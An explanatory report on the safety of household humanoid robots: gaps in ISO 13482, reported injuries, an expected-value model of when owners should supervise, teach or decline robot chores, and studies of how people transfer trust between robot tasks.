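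The 2014 edition contains no agreed figure for how hard a robot may hit someone. ISO cautioned that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts, and suggested that later editions might include more figures for children, older people and pregnant women. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that the update sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does include example methods for evaluating braking distance and for robots that board lifts, but these have little to do with tasks such as handing someone a cup of tea.

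The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 still appears to be the current one. ISO's catalogue entry for the second edition, *Robotics*, lists the replacement as a final draft in the approval phase. *ARC* and *Physical AI*, which came out in September and October 2026, both cite the 2014 edition. But the testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, on the "updated EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition is probably either close to publication or just out. A separate standard for household robots, IEC 63682, is also being developed, and BSI released a draft of the British version in January 2026, *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026).

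The update may offer owners less protection for their belongings. The 2014 ISO standard covered pets and property "where appropriate", although its main concern was harm to people. The 2024 draft drops that provision and limits its scope "primarily to human safety". If the final text keeps this wording, a robot could meet the standard and still regularly break things in the home.

Neither version seems to deal with learned behaviour in any detail. *ARC* goes further and argues that ISO's robot standards evaluate only physical behaviour, such as collision forces and emergency stops, and not whether a robot can handle ambiguous instructions or recognise when to decline a task. That slightly overstates the case, because the 2014 edition has a clause on "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". But the clause takes up about one page, compared with eight for robot motion, and the 2024 draft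 has similar proportions. The draft's headings don't mention machine learning, and its list of main changes includes cybersecurity, lifts and wearable robots. The final text may cover learned behaviour more fully, since Intertek's webinar discusses the influence of AI on safety.

ISO's separate guidance on machine learning in machinery, the technical report ISO/TR 22100-5, fits poorly with a robot that attempts anything on request. It covers learning systems that act within specific limits and excludes those "designed to act beyond specified limits" with unpredictable effects (ISO, 2021). A home robot has limits in the sense that its manufacturer can fix its top speed and grip force in advance, but the manufacturer can't fix what the robot will be holding or where it will put it down.

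ISO 13482 is also difficult to apply to unfamiliar tasks. The 2014 edition covers robots used for their intended purpose or in conditions the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. If the intended purpose is "any household chore", the manufacturer can foresee that owners will make strange requests, but not which ones. An owner could take compliance as a sign that the manufacturer had dealt with pinching joints and unstable wheels, but it would be weak evidence that the robot will avoid putting a tea towel on a hot hob.

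### Documented injuries and damage

Reports of domestic robots hurting people go back at least a decade, but most involve simpler machines. In February 2015, the Guardian reported that a robot vacuum cleaner had sucked in the hair of a South Korean woman who was asleep on her floor. She called the emergency services, and paramedics freed her without serious injury. The robot was doing its usual job, but its designers had apparently not planned for a person lying on the floor.

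The available cases involving humanoids are recent and less clear. *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) describes a video of a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest, and argues for keeping such robots away from children until they are safe. The video is good evidence that this can happen, but not of how often. In November 2025, CNBC reported that Figure's former head of product safety had sued the company, alleging that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations. Until a court has tested them, they are best treated as a claim about what such a machine could do.

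Nobody can calculate a meaningful injury rate for humanoids in homes from cases like these, because too few households have had one for long enough. The safety record of robot vacuums, which have worked in millions of homes, can't replace the missing data, because a vacuum weighs a few kilograms, stays on the floor and can't pick up a kettle.

The home trials are also too few to show how often robots injure people. Even if nobody was hurt in Figure's 420 trials in Bay Area homes, and the trials were independent, the injury rate could still be as high as about 0.7% per chore, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a household that gave its robot one chore a day would average two or three injuries a year.

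## When does it pay to watch, to teach or to decline?

If an owner knew how often the robot would drop the vase and how much a broken vase mattered, they could calculate whether to leave the robot alone, supervise it or decline. Nobody has those figures for an unfamiliar task, but a small model with invented figures can show how they combine and which affect the decision most. The model compares expected values, meaning the average result per attempt if the owner made the same choice many times.

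Let p be the robot's chance of success, G the gain from a success (mostly time saved) and L the loss from a failure, in the same units as G. Supervising costs the owner c, again mostly time, and prevents the loss from a failure with probability q. The three choices have these expected values:

- Leave the robot alone: pG − (1 − p)L
- Supervise: pG − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c
- Decline: 0

A supervised attempt causes a loss only when the robot fails and the owner doesn't prevent the damage, so the loss is multiplied by (1 − p)(1 − q). A failure that the owner catches in time counts as zero because the vase is intact but not on its shelf.

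### The break-even success rate

Leaving the robot alone beats declining when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

p = L / (G + L)

For the vase, take G = 3 and L = 9, the values that Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) assigned to a wine glass in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, in experiments where a person and a robot arm cleared a table. The break-even point is 9/12, or 75%, so the robot needs three successes to make up for each breakage. A can of fish earned 2 points if the robot cleared it and lost 4 if the robot dropped it, so its break-even point is 67%. Dropping a sealed water bottle lost no points, so the robot might as well try, even if it usually fails.

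The success rate a robot needs therefore depends on the chore. One participant told Sheidlower and colleagues that an estimated success rate "below 70% felt iffy". But a fixed threshold of 70% is right only when a failure does about 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good, so it would be too strict for the bottle and too lenient for the vase.

Doctors face the same calculation when deciding whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment and H its harm. This is the same formula, with B in place of G and H in place of L. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of lung clots and leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the formula predicts. But even though the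 researchers had told participants the calculated threshold, a model that also included intuition and anticipated regret fitted their decisions better than expected value alone. Robot owners may well depart from the formula too.

### Three choices for one vase

Now suppose that supervising costs 0.5 and prevents 80% of the losses.

| Chance of success | Leave alone | Supervise | Decline | Best choice |
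|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.40 | 2.26 | 0 | Leave alone |
| 60% | −1.80 | 0.58 | 0 | Supervise |
| 20% | −6.60 | −1.34 | 0 | Decline |

At a 60% success rate, successes add 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 per attempt. Failures subtract 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 if the owner is in another room, but only a fifth of that, 0.72, if the owner supervises. After subtracting 0.5 for the owner's time, a supervised attempt nets 0.58.

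Supervising saves (1 − p)qL on average, so it is worthwhile when that exceeds c, which for the vase is when the success rate is below about 93%. It is better than declining when p is above ((1 − q)L + c)/(G + (1 − q)L), or about 48%. An owner who can supervise should therefore do so when the success rate is between 48% and 93%. The 75% break-even point matters to an owner who is about to leave for work and must either let the robot try alone or tell it not to.

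Medicine has a similar pair of thresholds. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 model, co-developed by Pauker, in which a doctor does nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, orders a test if it is between the two, and treats without testing if it is above the upper one.

Declining scores zero only if the chore can wait. If someone has to do it anyway, the robot can be much less reliable and still be worth trying. Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev (2022), in *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams*, studied an arm that stacked Lego parts. They set a penalty of 100 for a person doing a task, 10 for a robot attempt and another 100 if the attempt failed. With those penalties, the robot should try whenever its chance of success is above 10%, because 10 + (1 − p) × 100 is then less than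 100. They set the penalty for failure that low because a person could quickly fix a badly stacked part, but a person can't quickly fix a smashed vase.

### When teaching repays its cost

Suppose teaching costs 10 and raises the robot's success rate with the vase from 60% to 95%. The owner can then stop supervising, and the value of each attempt rises by 1.82, from 0.58 to 2.40. The total gain is 9.10 after five uses and 10.92 after six, so it first exceeds the cost of teaching on the sixth use. If the owner moves the vase only once a year, that takes until the sixth year.

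An owner who judges each chore on its own will tend to teach too little. In the Lego experiment, a demonstration had a cost of 200, and a planner that compared only immediate costs never requested one because letting the robot fail had a lower cost. The planner that Vats and colleagues designed planned for all ten tasks together, requested demonstrations that would help with later tasks, and had the lowest total cost.

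The best choice depends heavily on how much of a burden teaching is for the user. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) represents this burden as a numerical penalty and tests a newer planner, COIL, on simulated users who had 15 objects to move. When the penalty for a lesson was 50, COIL asked for about 4.4 lessons on average. When it was 200, COIL asked for about 0.4 and left about 13 of the 15 objects to the person, at a penalty of 80 each. The researchers chose these penalties, so the results show how a sensible planner responds to the burden of teaching but don't measure that burden for a real owner.

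Lessons can also fail. In a test on a physical conveyor belt, COIL's robot couldn't learn to pick up a white mug, possibly because the shiny surface interfered with its camera. COIL then assigned all the mugs to the person, while a rival planner kept requesting the same lesson. If the vase lesson had a 50% chance of working, its average benefit would halve to 0.91 per use, and the lesson would take eleven uses to break even.

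Teaching the robot can be worthwhile even if the owner still has to supervise afterwards. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), more demonstrations raised one policy's success rate at putting a ball in a basket from 40% to 70%. A similar improvement with the vase would move the owner from declining the task to supervising it, which would be worth 1.06 per use.

### How uncertain the success rate is

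These calculations treat p as known, but an owner will usually have only a few attempts to go on. Suppose the robot has shelved similar vases in 4 of 5 attempts. At 80%, it appears to clear the 75% break-even point. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate r after n attempts:

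|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With r = 0.8 and n = 5, solving for p gives a Wilson range of about 38% to 96%. (The wider range quoted earlier for five attempts comes from a more cautious method.) The Wilson range includes the 75% break-even point and extends below 48% and above 93%, so the evidence is compatible with declining, supervising or leaving the robot alone.

Supervising is the safest choice in this situation. If the true success rate were 38%, supervising would be about 0.5 worse than declining, while letting the robot work unsupervised would be more than 4 worse. If the true rate were 96%, supervising would be only about 0.2 worse than the best option, while declining would be about 2.5 worse.

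An owner who can't supervise needs a single best estimate of the robot's success rate, and the raw 80% is too optimistic for that. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, treats all success rates as equally likely before any attempts. On that assumption, the average estimate after k successes in n attempts is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Four successes in five attempts give 5/7, or 71%, which is below the break-even point, so this owner should decline.

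By the same formula, 13 successes in a row would raise the estimate to just over 93%, and the owner could stop supervising. An owner who wanted the whole Wilson interval above that threshold would need 52 in a row.

Few owners will collect that many attempts, and even laboratories often fall short. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated test of general-purpose policies, recommends at least 100 attempts at a task before drawing conclusions about it. When Cowling tested the same trained models twice on the same ten arrangements of objects, the two scores differed by an average of 2 successes out of 10. One policy succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, which gave a confidence interval of 55% to 82%, so a true success rate of 75% could not be ruled out.

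A modest improvement from teaching is also hard to distinguish from chance. According to *Physical AI*, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. Detecting a jump from 60% to 95% would take only about 20 attempts before the lesson and 20 after.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that claims about new objects depend on how many objects the researchers tried, not how many trials they ran. Fifty successes with one sturdy vase are good evidence that a robot can handle that vase, but weak evidence that it can handle a narrow one. The interval around the success rate also assumes that the next attempt resembles the earlier ones, which isn't true under distribution shift.

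### What the model leaves out

The model treats q as a fixed number, but it depends on how quickly the owner reacts and how the robot fails. MITRE, an American research organisation, cites a 1976 analysis that divides a response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. Even if an owner managed each step 93% of the time, q would be only about 80%. A vase that slips from a height of 1.5 metres hits the floor in about 0.55 seconds, leaving little time to catch it. An arm slowly pushing a pot towards the edge of a stove leaves much more time to react. If the robot succeeds 60% of the time, supervising it as it handles the vase is better than declining only if q is above about 64%.

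The owner can improve q by intervening earlier, as soon as the vase starts to tilt, but will also stop some attempts that would have succeeded. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) includes such false alarms in an expected-value test for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. If the owner stopped one in five attempts that would have succeeded, the value of supervising at 60% would fall from 0.58 to 0.22. Only experiments can establish how often people step in at the right moment.

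L is an average over different failures, and a rare but severe one can account for most of it. Suppose 99 failures in 100 each cause a loss of 1, and the other injures someone, a loss of 1,000. The average loss is then about 11, and with G = 3 the break-even point is 79%. An owner who considered only the usual failure would put the break-even point at 25%.

The loss may also fall on someone else. If a robot floods a bathroom, the owner may lose 1 from a wet floor while the neighbour below loses 9 from a ruined ceiling. The break-even point is 25% if only the owner's loss is counted and 77% if both are. Counting both still doesn't settle whether the arrangement is fair to the neighbour, who bears most of the risk, gets none of the convenience and hasn't agreed to it.

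For a very serious harm, L is 1,000 and the other values are the same as for the vase. With a 95% success rate, leaving the robot alone is worth −47.15 and supervising it −7.65, so declining is best. The robot would need to succeed 99.7% of the time before the owner could leave it alone, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 1,000 attempts without a failure.

Some people would object to the calculation itself, because any finite L allows enough small conveniences to outweigh a child's scalded hand. In COIL, for example, Vats and colleagues describe the safety rules as constraints the robot "must not violate", yet the planner's penalty for a violation is 100, only 20 more than its penalty for asking a person to do the task. A workable rule has to cap the probability of serious injury, and apply that cap before counting any time saved. Refusing every task that could possibly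 injure someone would rule out nearly everything, since any moving arm might hit somebody. On present evidence, moving a pan of hot oil past a toddler would exceed the cap, while the vase could go on to the calculation.

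## How do people judge a robot on a task they have not seen it do?

An owner who has never watched the robot handle a vase still has to estimate p, the robot's chance of success, even if only by a hunch. Trust here means this belief that the robot can do a given task. Owners often base it on how the robot did at a different task. If the robot put the mugs away yesterday without breaking any, the owner may conclude that it can probably manage the vase. Researchers call this trust transfer.

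### Two successes or two failures

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, measured trust transfer in 32 people with an average age of 24. They recruited them through an online advertisement and flyers on a university campus. They ran the same experiment in two settings. In one, a Fetch robot, which has wheels and a single arm, did household tasks live in a laboratory that resembled a studio flat. In the other, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a simulated self-driving car.

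The household setting had twelve tasks. In six, the robot picked up and placed an object, such as a bottle of soda or a glass cup. In the other six, it moved around the room, for example to the door or behind a walking person. Participants sorted the tasks by type and difficulty, then rated on a 7-point scale how much they trusted the robot to do three of them. Next they watched it either succeed or fail at two other tasks of the same type and difficulty, then rated the original three again. The researchers programmed every outcome in advance and kept the failures mild. The gripper missed the object, or the robot drove to the wrong place.

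Trust depended heavily on the type of task. After the demonstrations, participants' trust in the robot on watched and unseen tasks differed by an average of 0.28 points if the two tasks were of the same type, and 1.78 points if they weren't. For example, someone who gave the robot 6 for the soda bottle might also give it 6 for a can of crisps, but only 4 for following a person. The demonstrations also changed ratings more for tasks of the same type, though ratings for the other type changed a little. The pattern was the same for the simulated car.

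Among people who had seen successes, trust also carried over more fully to easier tasks than to harder ones. With the car, the average gap in trust was 1.25 points for easier tasks and 2.43 for harder ones. For the household tasks, the article prints a gap of 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, which contradicts its own conclusion. These two numbers are probably swapped. The driving result shows the opposite pattern, and an earlier summary of the work, *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks* (2019), reports smaller gaps for easier tasks in both settings.

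Distrust seemed to spread in the opposite direction, from a failed task to harder ones more than to easier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only about half the participants saw failures, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about their trust in the robot as a whole. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks like the ones they had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in tasks of the other type. Asking owners whether they trust their robot therefore does not reveal much about whether they would trust it with a type of task they have not seen it do.

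The people who gave these ratings had nothing at stake. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) studied decisions to delegate, and examined what people infer about a robot's intentions as well as its abilities. According to Soh's group, that study and the table-clearing experiment, which measured behaviour as well as ratings, also found that trust transfers across tasks.

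### A formula for trust in a new task

Soh and colleagues turned their findings into a mathematical model called a Gaussian process. The model places every task at a point in an abstract space, so that tasks people consider alike lie close together. A success raises trust in the task itself and, by a smaller amount, in its neighbours. Each task also has a starting value, which is lower if the task looks hard. After a single demonstration, and leaving out a term for how unsure the person is, the model comes to roughly this:

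trust in the new task = Φ(m + a × k)

Here m is the starting value, and a is the weight of the demonstration, positive for a success and negative for a failure. The similarity k between the two tasks runs from 1 for identical tasks down towards 0. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

Suppose an owner has watched the robot shelve one mug. Let *a* be 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. The other values are invented.

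| New task | m | k | Trust before | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelve a plastic bowl | 0.3 | 0.8 | 62% | 86% | 31% |
| Shelve a vase | −0.5 | 0.8 | 31% | 62% | 10% |
| Answer the front door | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 54% | 46% |

For the vase, one success with a mug gives −0.5 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.3, and Φ(0.3) is 62%. On the earlier figures, an owner should decline at 31% and supervise at 62%, so this success would change the decision.

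Trust transfers better from hard tasks to easy ones because of the starting value. Similarity, k, is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference. If k between the vase and the bowl is also 0.8, a success with the vase raises trust in the bowl to 86%, while a success with the bowl raises trust in the vase only to 62%.

The model predicted participants' ratings better than one that gave each person a single level of trust for all tasks, both for people and for tasks left out of the fitting. *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks* reports that a neural network did better still on the left-out tasks, so people may not update their beliefs as neatly as the formula implies. Both models estimated how similar tasks were from the words in their descriptions, such as "pick and place an apple". That is a reasonable way to predict what a person will believe,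 but such a description contains little information about where the apple is or how the arm has to reach it.

### Experiments in which trust did not transfer

In *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024) expected people's trust in a robot to carry over from one task environment to another, but mostly did not find this. In their first study, 26 people spent three minutes on a virtual spaceship with a robot that repaired damaged tubes on request. They then moved to a virtual warehouse and rated the same robot on ten new tasks. Another 25 people saw the robot only in the warehouse, standing still. On a 5-point scale, its median capability rating was 3.60 among those who had worked with it and 3.55 among those who hadn't.

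The one clear exception was fixing broken equipment, where median trust was 3.5 with experience and 2 without. On the spaceship, participants had seen a welder come out of the robot's body, but in the warehouse it was not obvious that the robot had one. Experience may have raised trust in this task simply because participants learned that the robot had the tool.

A second study added 29 people whose robot made four errors during the spaceship tutorial. For example, it announced the wrong destination and reported that a damaged tube was fine. Their median rating of the robot's capability in the warehouse was 3.55, the same as for people with no experience of the robot. But the errors were brief and the robot eventually completed the repair, so this was a weaker test of distrust than two outright failures.

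In the third study, 52 people online watched videos of the robot doing one warehouse task and rated how much they trusted it to do another. They did this for four pairs of tasks, then rated how similar the tasks in each pair were. Similarity had no overall effect on trust. Trust was higher for more similar tasks in 12 people, lower in 23, and unrelated to similarity in 17. Law and colleagues conclude that trust transfer depends on the individual. But each person's pattern rests on only four points, so a few odd ratings could reverse it, and much of this variation may be noise.

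Differences in method could explain why the two sets of results differ. Soh's group measured trust before and after the demonstrations, which removes each person's starting opinion of a task, while the online study took only one rating. Soh's participants also sorted the tasks into groups beforehand, which may have encouraged them to rate by group. Their robot stayed in one setting, whereas the online study's spaceship and warehouse had little in common. An owner who watches the robot stack mugs and then asks it to handle a vase in the same kitchen is closer to Soh's experiment. Owners probably do transfer trust in that situation, though perhaps less clearly than the gap between 0.28 and 1.78 suggests.

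### Tasks that look alike to a person but not to a policy

Soh's experiment could not show whether people's trust was justified, because the researchers had scripted the robot's actions. When a robot runs on a learned policy, similarity and difficulty, the two factors in the formula, can each mislead people.

A robot can fail after a change that most people would say leaves its task the same. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested the π0.5 model on a physical robot arm by moving a box a short distance and putting another object where it had been, with the instruction unchanged. With the box in its usual place, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials of a pick-and-place task and all ten of a task that involved moving an object across the table. After the swap, it succeeded once in ten trials of the first task and never in the second. In simulation, the same kind of swap cut its success rate from 97% to 22%,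 but the rate stayed above 90% after the addition of an object of the same colour or shape as the target, which might well confuse a person.

A policy that follows the scene instead of the instruction can also respond the same way to tasks that a person would consider different. Testers gave the policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) a changed task in a familiar scene, and when it failed, it typically did the task it had trained on instead.

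*Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) defines similarity in a way that suits a policy better, by whether the training data contain a recording whose movements would also work for the new task. Suppose the task is to put a lemon on a plate. If the only difference from a recording is some extra objects on the table, the old movements still work, and the policy only has to handle a new view. If the lemon is somewhere else, the arm has to move differently, which the paper treats as a larger departure from the recording. The team's software finds the closest recordings by comparing the numbers that a VLA policy computes internally from images and instructions, then uses a vision-language model to identify what has changed.

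On 35 benchmark tasks, the best version of the software agreed with the human labels 77% of the time. Many of the disagreements involved changes too subtle for the vision-language model to detect, so they weren't all human errors. In a separate dataset, however, the software did reveal a human error, as labellers had classed some scenes as familiar even though a person was standing in the background. The method is less accurate with soft objects. With the same vision-language model, it classified 92.5% of pick-and-place tasks correctly but only 55% of dress-folding tasks. It also needs the robot's training data, which an owner doesn't have.

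What counts as similar can differ between robots. In simulated tests, *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) found that turning the wrist camera by 10 degrees made π0.5 succeed about 40% less often but hardly affected two other policies. An owner who has learned which changes make one robot fail may have to learn this again for the next robot.

People's sense of how hard a task is can also mislead them, because a robot may fail at something they find easy, such as timing a grab. *RoboDyna* (2026) had twelve people with a background in robotics control a simulated robot through tasks with moving objects, and compared their results with those of policies on the same unseen variations. The people succeeded in 50.2% of episodes and the best policy in 14%. When an object's motion followed a repeating pattern, people still did well, while both VLA policies almost never succeeded.

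### How well do people predict success?

The direct way to test people's judgement is to ask them for the robot's percentage chance of success before it tries each new task, then compare their answers with how often it succeeds. Sheidlower and colleagues came close to this in 2026. In one of their 16 tasks, participants learned that the robot's own estimate for putting a can of Coke in a basket was 3 successes in 5 tries, and that it had succeeded at a similar task 7 times out of 10. But they rated how surprised they were, and whether they had had enough information to predict the outcome, after seeing it. People tend to find events more foreseeable once they know what happened, so these ratings could make participants look like better forecasters than they were.

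*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports 18,972 examples of people forecasting a language model's performance. People estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. When the questions were paired randomly, most people didn't revise. The researchers used the revisions to model which questions people would entrust to real language models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the larger models of the time could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would entrust to them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

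A robot that is at least as good as another at every task can still break more, because its owner may trust it with things it can't do. Vafa and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model that can do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Anyone who saw it solve the harder problems would trust it with the easier ones. A robot could have a similar gap. Suppose one robot can shelve only mugs, and its owner has learned to ask for nothing else. A second robot can shelve mugs and vases but drops wine glasses. Its owner sees it shelve a vase, assumes a wine glass is no harder, and asks it to shelve one, which it drops.

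Soh's participants were most willing to infer that a robot that could do a hard task could also do an easier one. That inference is risky with robots. Sheidlower's arm was far better at moving a pot than at pushing down a toaster lever, but an owner who had seen it move the pot would probably have trusted it to work the toaster.

### Looks, speech and promotional videos

Before owners have seen a robot do anything, they judge it mainly by its body. In an experiment by Kwon and colleagues, summarised by Law and colleagues, people formed different expectations of robots from their appearance alone. After watching a video of a robot that lacked an ability its shape suggested, they were willing to lower their expectations. So owners may well begin by trusting a robot with five-fingered hands more than its software justifies, but they can correct this by watching it work. The correction may not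 apply far beyond the task they watched.

The warehouse study suggests that people start with a fairly generous view of a robot's capability. Participants who had only seen the robot standing still rated its capability above the middle of the scale. They also spent about 9.5% of their time looking at objects relevant to the tasks, compared with 5.2% for people who had already worked with the robot. This may be because those who hadn't worked with it had to judge the tasks from the surroundings.

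The effect of fluent speech is less clear. A fair test would have two robots move identically but speak with different fluency, then ask people which one they would trust with a vase. The faulty spaceship robot is only weak evidence. Its errors were largely in what it said, and they didn't noticeably lower people's ratings of its other abilities, but polished speech might still raise such ratings. Any trust that NEO gained by talking well would be misplaced, because the model that does its chores is separate from the one that talks.

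A promotional video can mislead even a careful viewer because it may not show whether a person is controlling the robot. In January 2024, Elon Musk posted a clip of Tesla's Optimus folding a shirt, then added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. The demonstrations of NEO that Компьютерра described also relied on a human operator. People can miss such help even when they are taking part. On the virtual spaceship, participants believed the robot was responding to their voices on its own, but a researcher in the next room was interpreting what they said.

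Viewers who mistake a hidden operator's work for the robot's own can overestimate the robot, and by how much depends on the task. In *RoboDyna*'s tests, people steering the robot succeeded about 3.6 times as often as the best policy, so the overestimate would be large. π0.7 matched expert operators at folding shirts, so there the same mistake would make little difference to a viewer's estimate.

A video with no operator can still make a robot look more capable than it is, because viewers don't know how many takes it needed. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, and the company can publish only that one. No study cited here measured how much such a clip raises trust in the robot on other chores, but two scripted successes changed how Soh's participants rated the robot on tasks they had never seen it try.

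## Does performance information help people decide?

A promotional clip shows one success out of an unknown number of attempts. A maker could instead tell owners how often the robot succeeds at a task and what happens when it fails. Sheidlower and colleagues tested whether people outside robotics can use such information. They ran an online study with 112 participants and a smaller in-person study with a real robot. They excluded 11 online participants who didn't finish or kept getting a simple check question wrong. Of the remaining 101, 74 had little or no experience with robots.

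### Four kinds of information

Participants could see a success rate, a failure case or both. Each could be either the robot's forecast for the requested task or its record on a similar task. The study's instructions illustrated this with a robot that has to pour corn from a bowl into a pan.

| | Forecast for the requested task | Record on a similar task (pouring milk into a bowl) |
|---|---|---|
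| Success rate | 8 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Failure case | Spills corn onto the floor, or pours none | Knocked over the carton and couldn't pick it up |

The four kinds of information make 16 combinations, from none to all four. Each participant judged 16 tasks, one with each combination. They read the request, looked at a still image of the robot and rated a list of statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Then they watched a video of the robot attempting the task. The researchers chose a success or a failure at random, weighted by the real success rate, so about four in five viewers saw the robot succeed at a task with an 80% success rate.

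The researchers took success rates and failures from published tests and presented them as the robot's own estimates, which guaranteed that the estimates were accurate. The study therefore shows how people respond to accurate estimates, and a real robot's estimates will often be less accurate.

### What made people comfortable

Each kind of information made participants feel better informed, and success rates made more difference than failure cases. But the amount of information hardly affected whether they would be comfortable with the robot doing the task in their home or would trust it to do the task on its own, explaining only about 1% of the variation in those answers. The success rate itself explained about 26%, and higher rates made people more comfortable. Neither kind of failure case made them more comfortable.

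At the end, participants rated how useful each kind of information was for deciding whether to use the robot. Of these participants, 84% called the similar task's success rate useful, and 79% said the same of the estimated success rate. Fewer called the failure cases useful, at 71% for the similar task's and 63% for the estimated ones.

In the second study, 14 people in the lobby of a university building watched a robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. Most of them also rated all four kinds of information as useful. The ratings did not differ significantly between kinds, but 14 people are too few to rule out a difference. Besides damage, the lobby participants asked about things the online participants had mostly ignored, such as how much space the robot would take up and how much installation it would need.

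### Predicting success or failure

Sheidlower and colleagues inferred online participants' predictions from how much they agreed with a statement about being confident that the robot would succeed. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of success, and every other answer, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. By this measure, only the estimated success rate significantly improved accuracy, and people who had it were right 61.9% of the time.

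Someone who always predicted success, without reading anything, would have been right about 66% of the time, the average success rate. Participants who saw the estimate on screen could have been right about 76% of the time by predicting success whenever it was above half and failure for the other four tasks (stacking cups, moving the carrot, moving the tea and pressing the toaster lever). No rule based only on the success rates could do better on average, because the video each person saw was chosen at random.

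How the researchers coded neutral answers may explain much of this 14-point gap. Suppose a participant agreed for tasks with a success rate of 80% or more, chose "neutral" for the four tasks between 60% and 75%, and disagreed for the rest. These sensible answers would score only about 67%, because a neutral answer is marked wrong whenever the robot succeeds, which happens 70% of the time for a task with a 70% success rate. The 61.9% is therefore poor evidence that people misunderstood the estimates, though it is also far from showing that they used them well.

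Participants may also have been overconfident. When they were most confident, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues consider this a possible miscalibration, but "strongly agree" doesn't correspond to any particular percentage, so participants may have meant a success rate close to 75%.

### The record on a similar task

The success rate on a similar task, which most participants called useful, was a bad guide to success on these tasks. Predicting success whenever that rate was above half would have been right only about 49% of the time. On average, the similar task's rate differed from the requested task's rate by 30 percentage points, while guessing 66% for every task would have been off by only about 19 points. Requested tasks even tended to have lower success rates when the similar task's rate was higher (a correlation of about −0.5), although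 16 tasks are too few to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

Part of the problem is that nine of the 16 similar tasks were done by a different model on a different robot arm. For example, one model worked the toaster, with a success rate of 20%, while another did the similar task, closing an oven door, with a rate of 80%. A robot that reported only its own history would avoid this mismatch, but it could still mislead its owner, because the same model did the soup and tea tasks and their rates also differed by 60 points.

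Nineteen participants said that the value of a real record depended on how similar the tasks were. One said they would disregard a record from a task that was too different and "just use my gut". But participants had little information for judging similarity. Even the three labellers, who had seen videos of every task, chose these mismatched pairs.

Real records were favoured in 31 answers and estimates in 30. Eighteen people said they trusted the estimates and 11 were sceptical. One person who preferred real data called it "tangible evidence" of reliability. That preference would be sensible with a real robot, whose forecasts could be badly wrong. In this study, however, the supposed estimates were real results for the requested task, so people who preferred the records were choosing the weaker evidence.

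Another 13 participants asked for real results on the requested task, and eight wanted to watch the robot try it repeatedly. Nobody can supply those results for an unfamiliar task, but an owner could watch a few attempts with a plastic vase before trusting the robot with a glass one.

### Warnings that don't reassure

A failure case can be useful without making people more comfortable overall. Reading that the robot may push a pot towards the edge of the stove ought to make someone less comfortable about leaving it alone, while reading that it may fail to press the toaster lever can reassure them. These reactions could cancel out across many tasks, even if people understood the warnings perfectly.

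In the vase calculation, knowing about a failure case can change how much harm the owner expects and how well they can prevent it, though it doesn't change the robot's chance of success. Suppose an owner learns that the robot tends to let go of the vase too early, and so keeps a hand under it at the end. If this prevented 90% of the losses instead of 80%, a supervised attempt at a 60% success rate would be worth 0.94 instead of 0.58, though the owner might feel no more comfortable than before.

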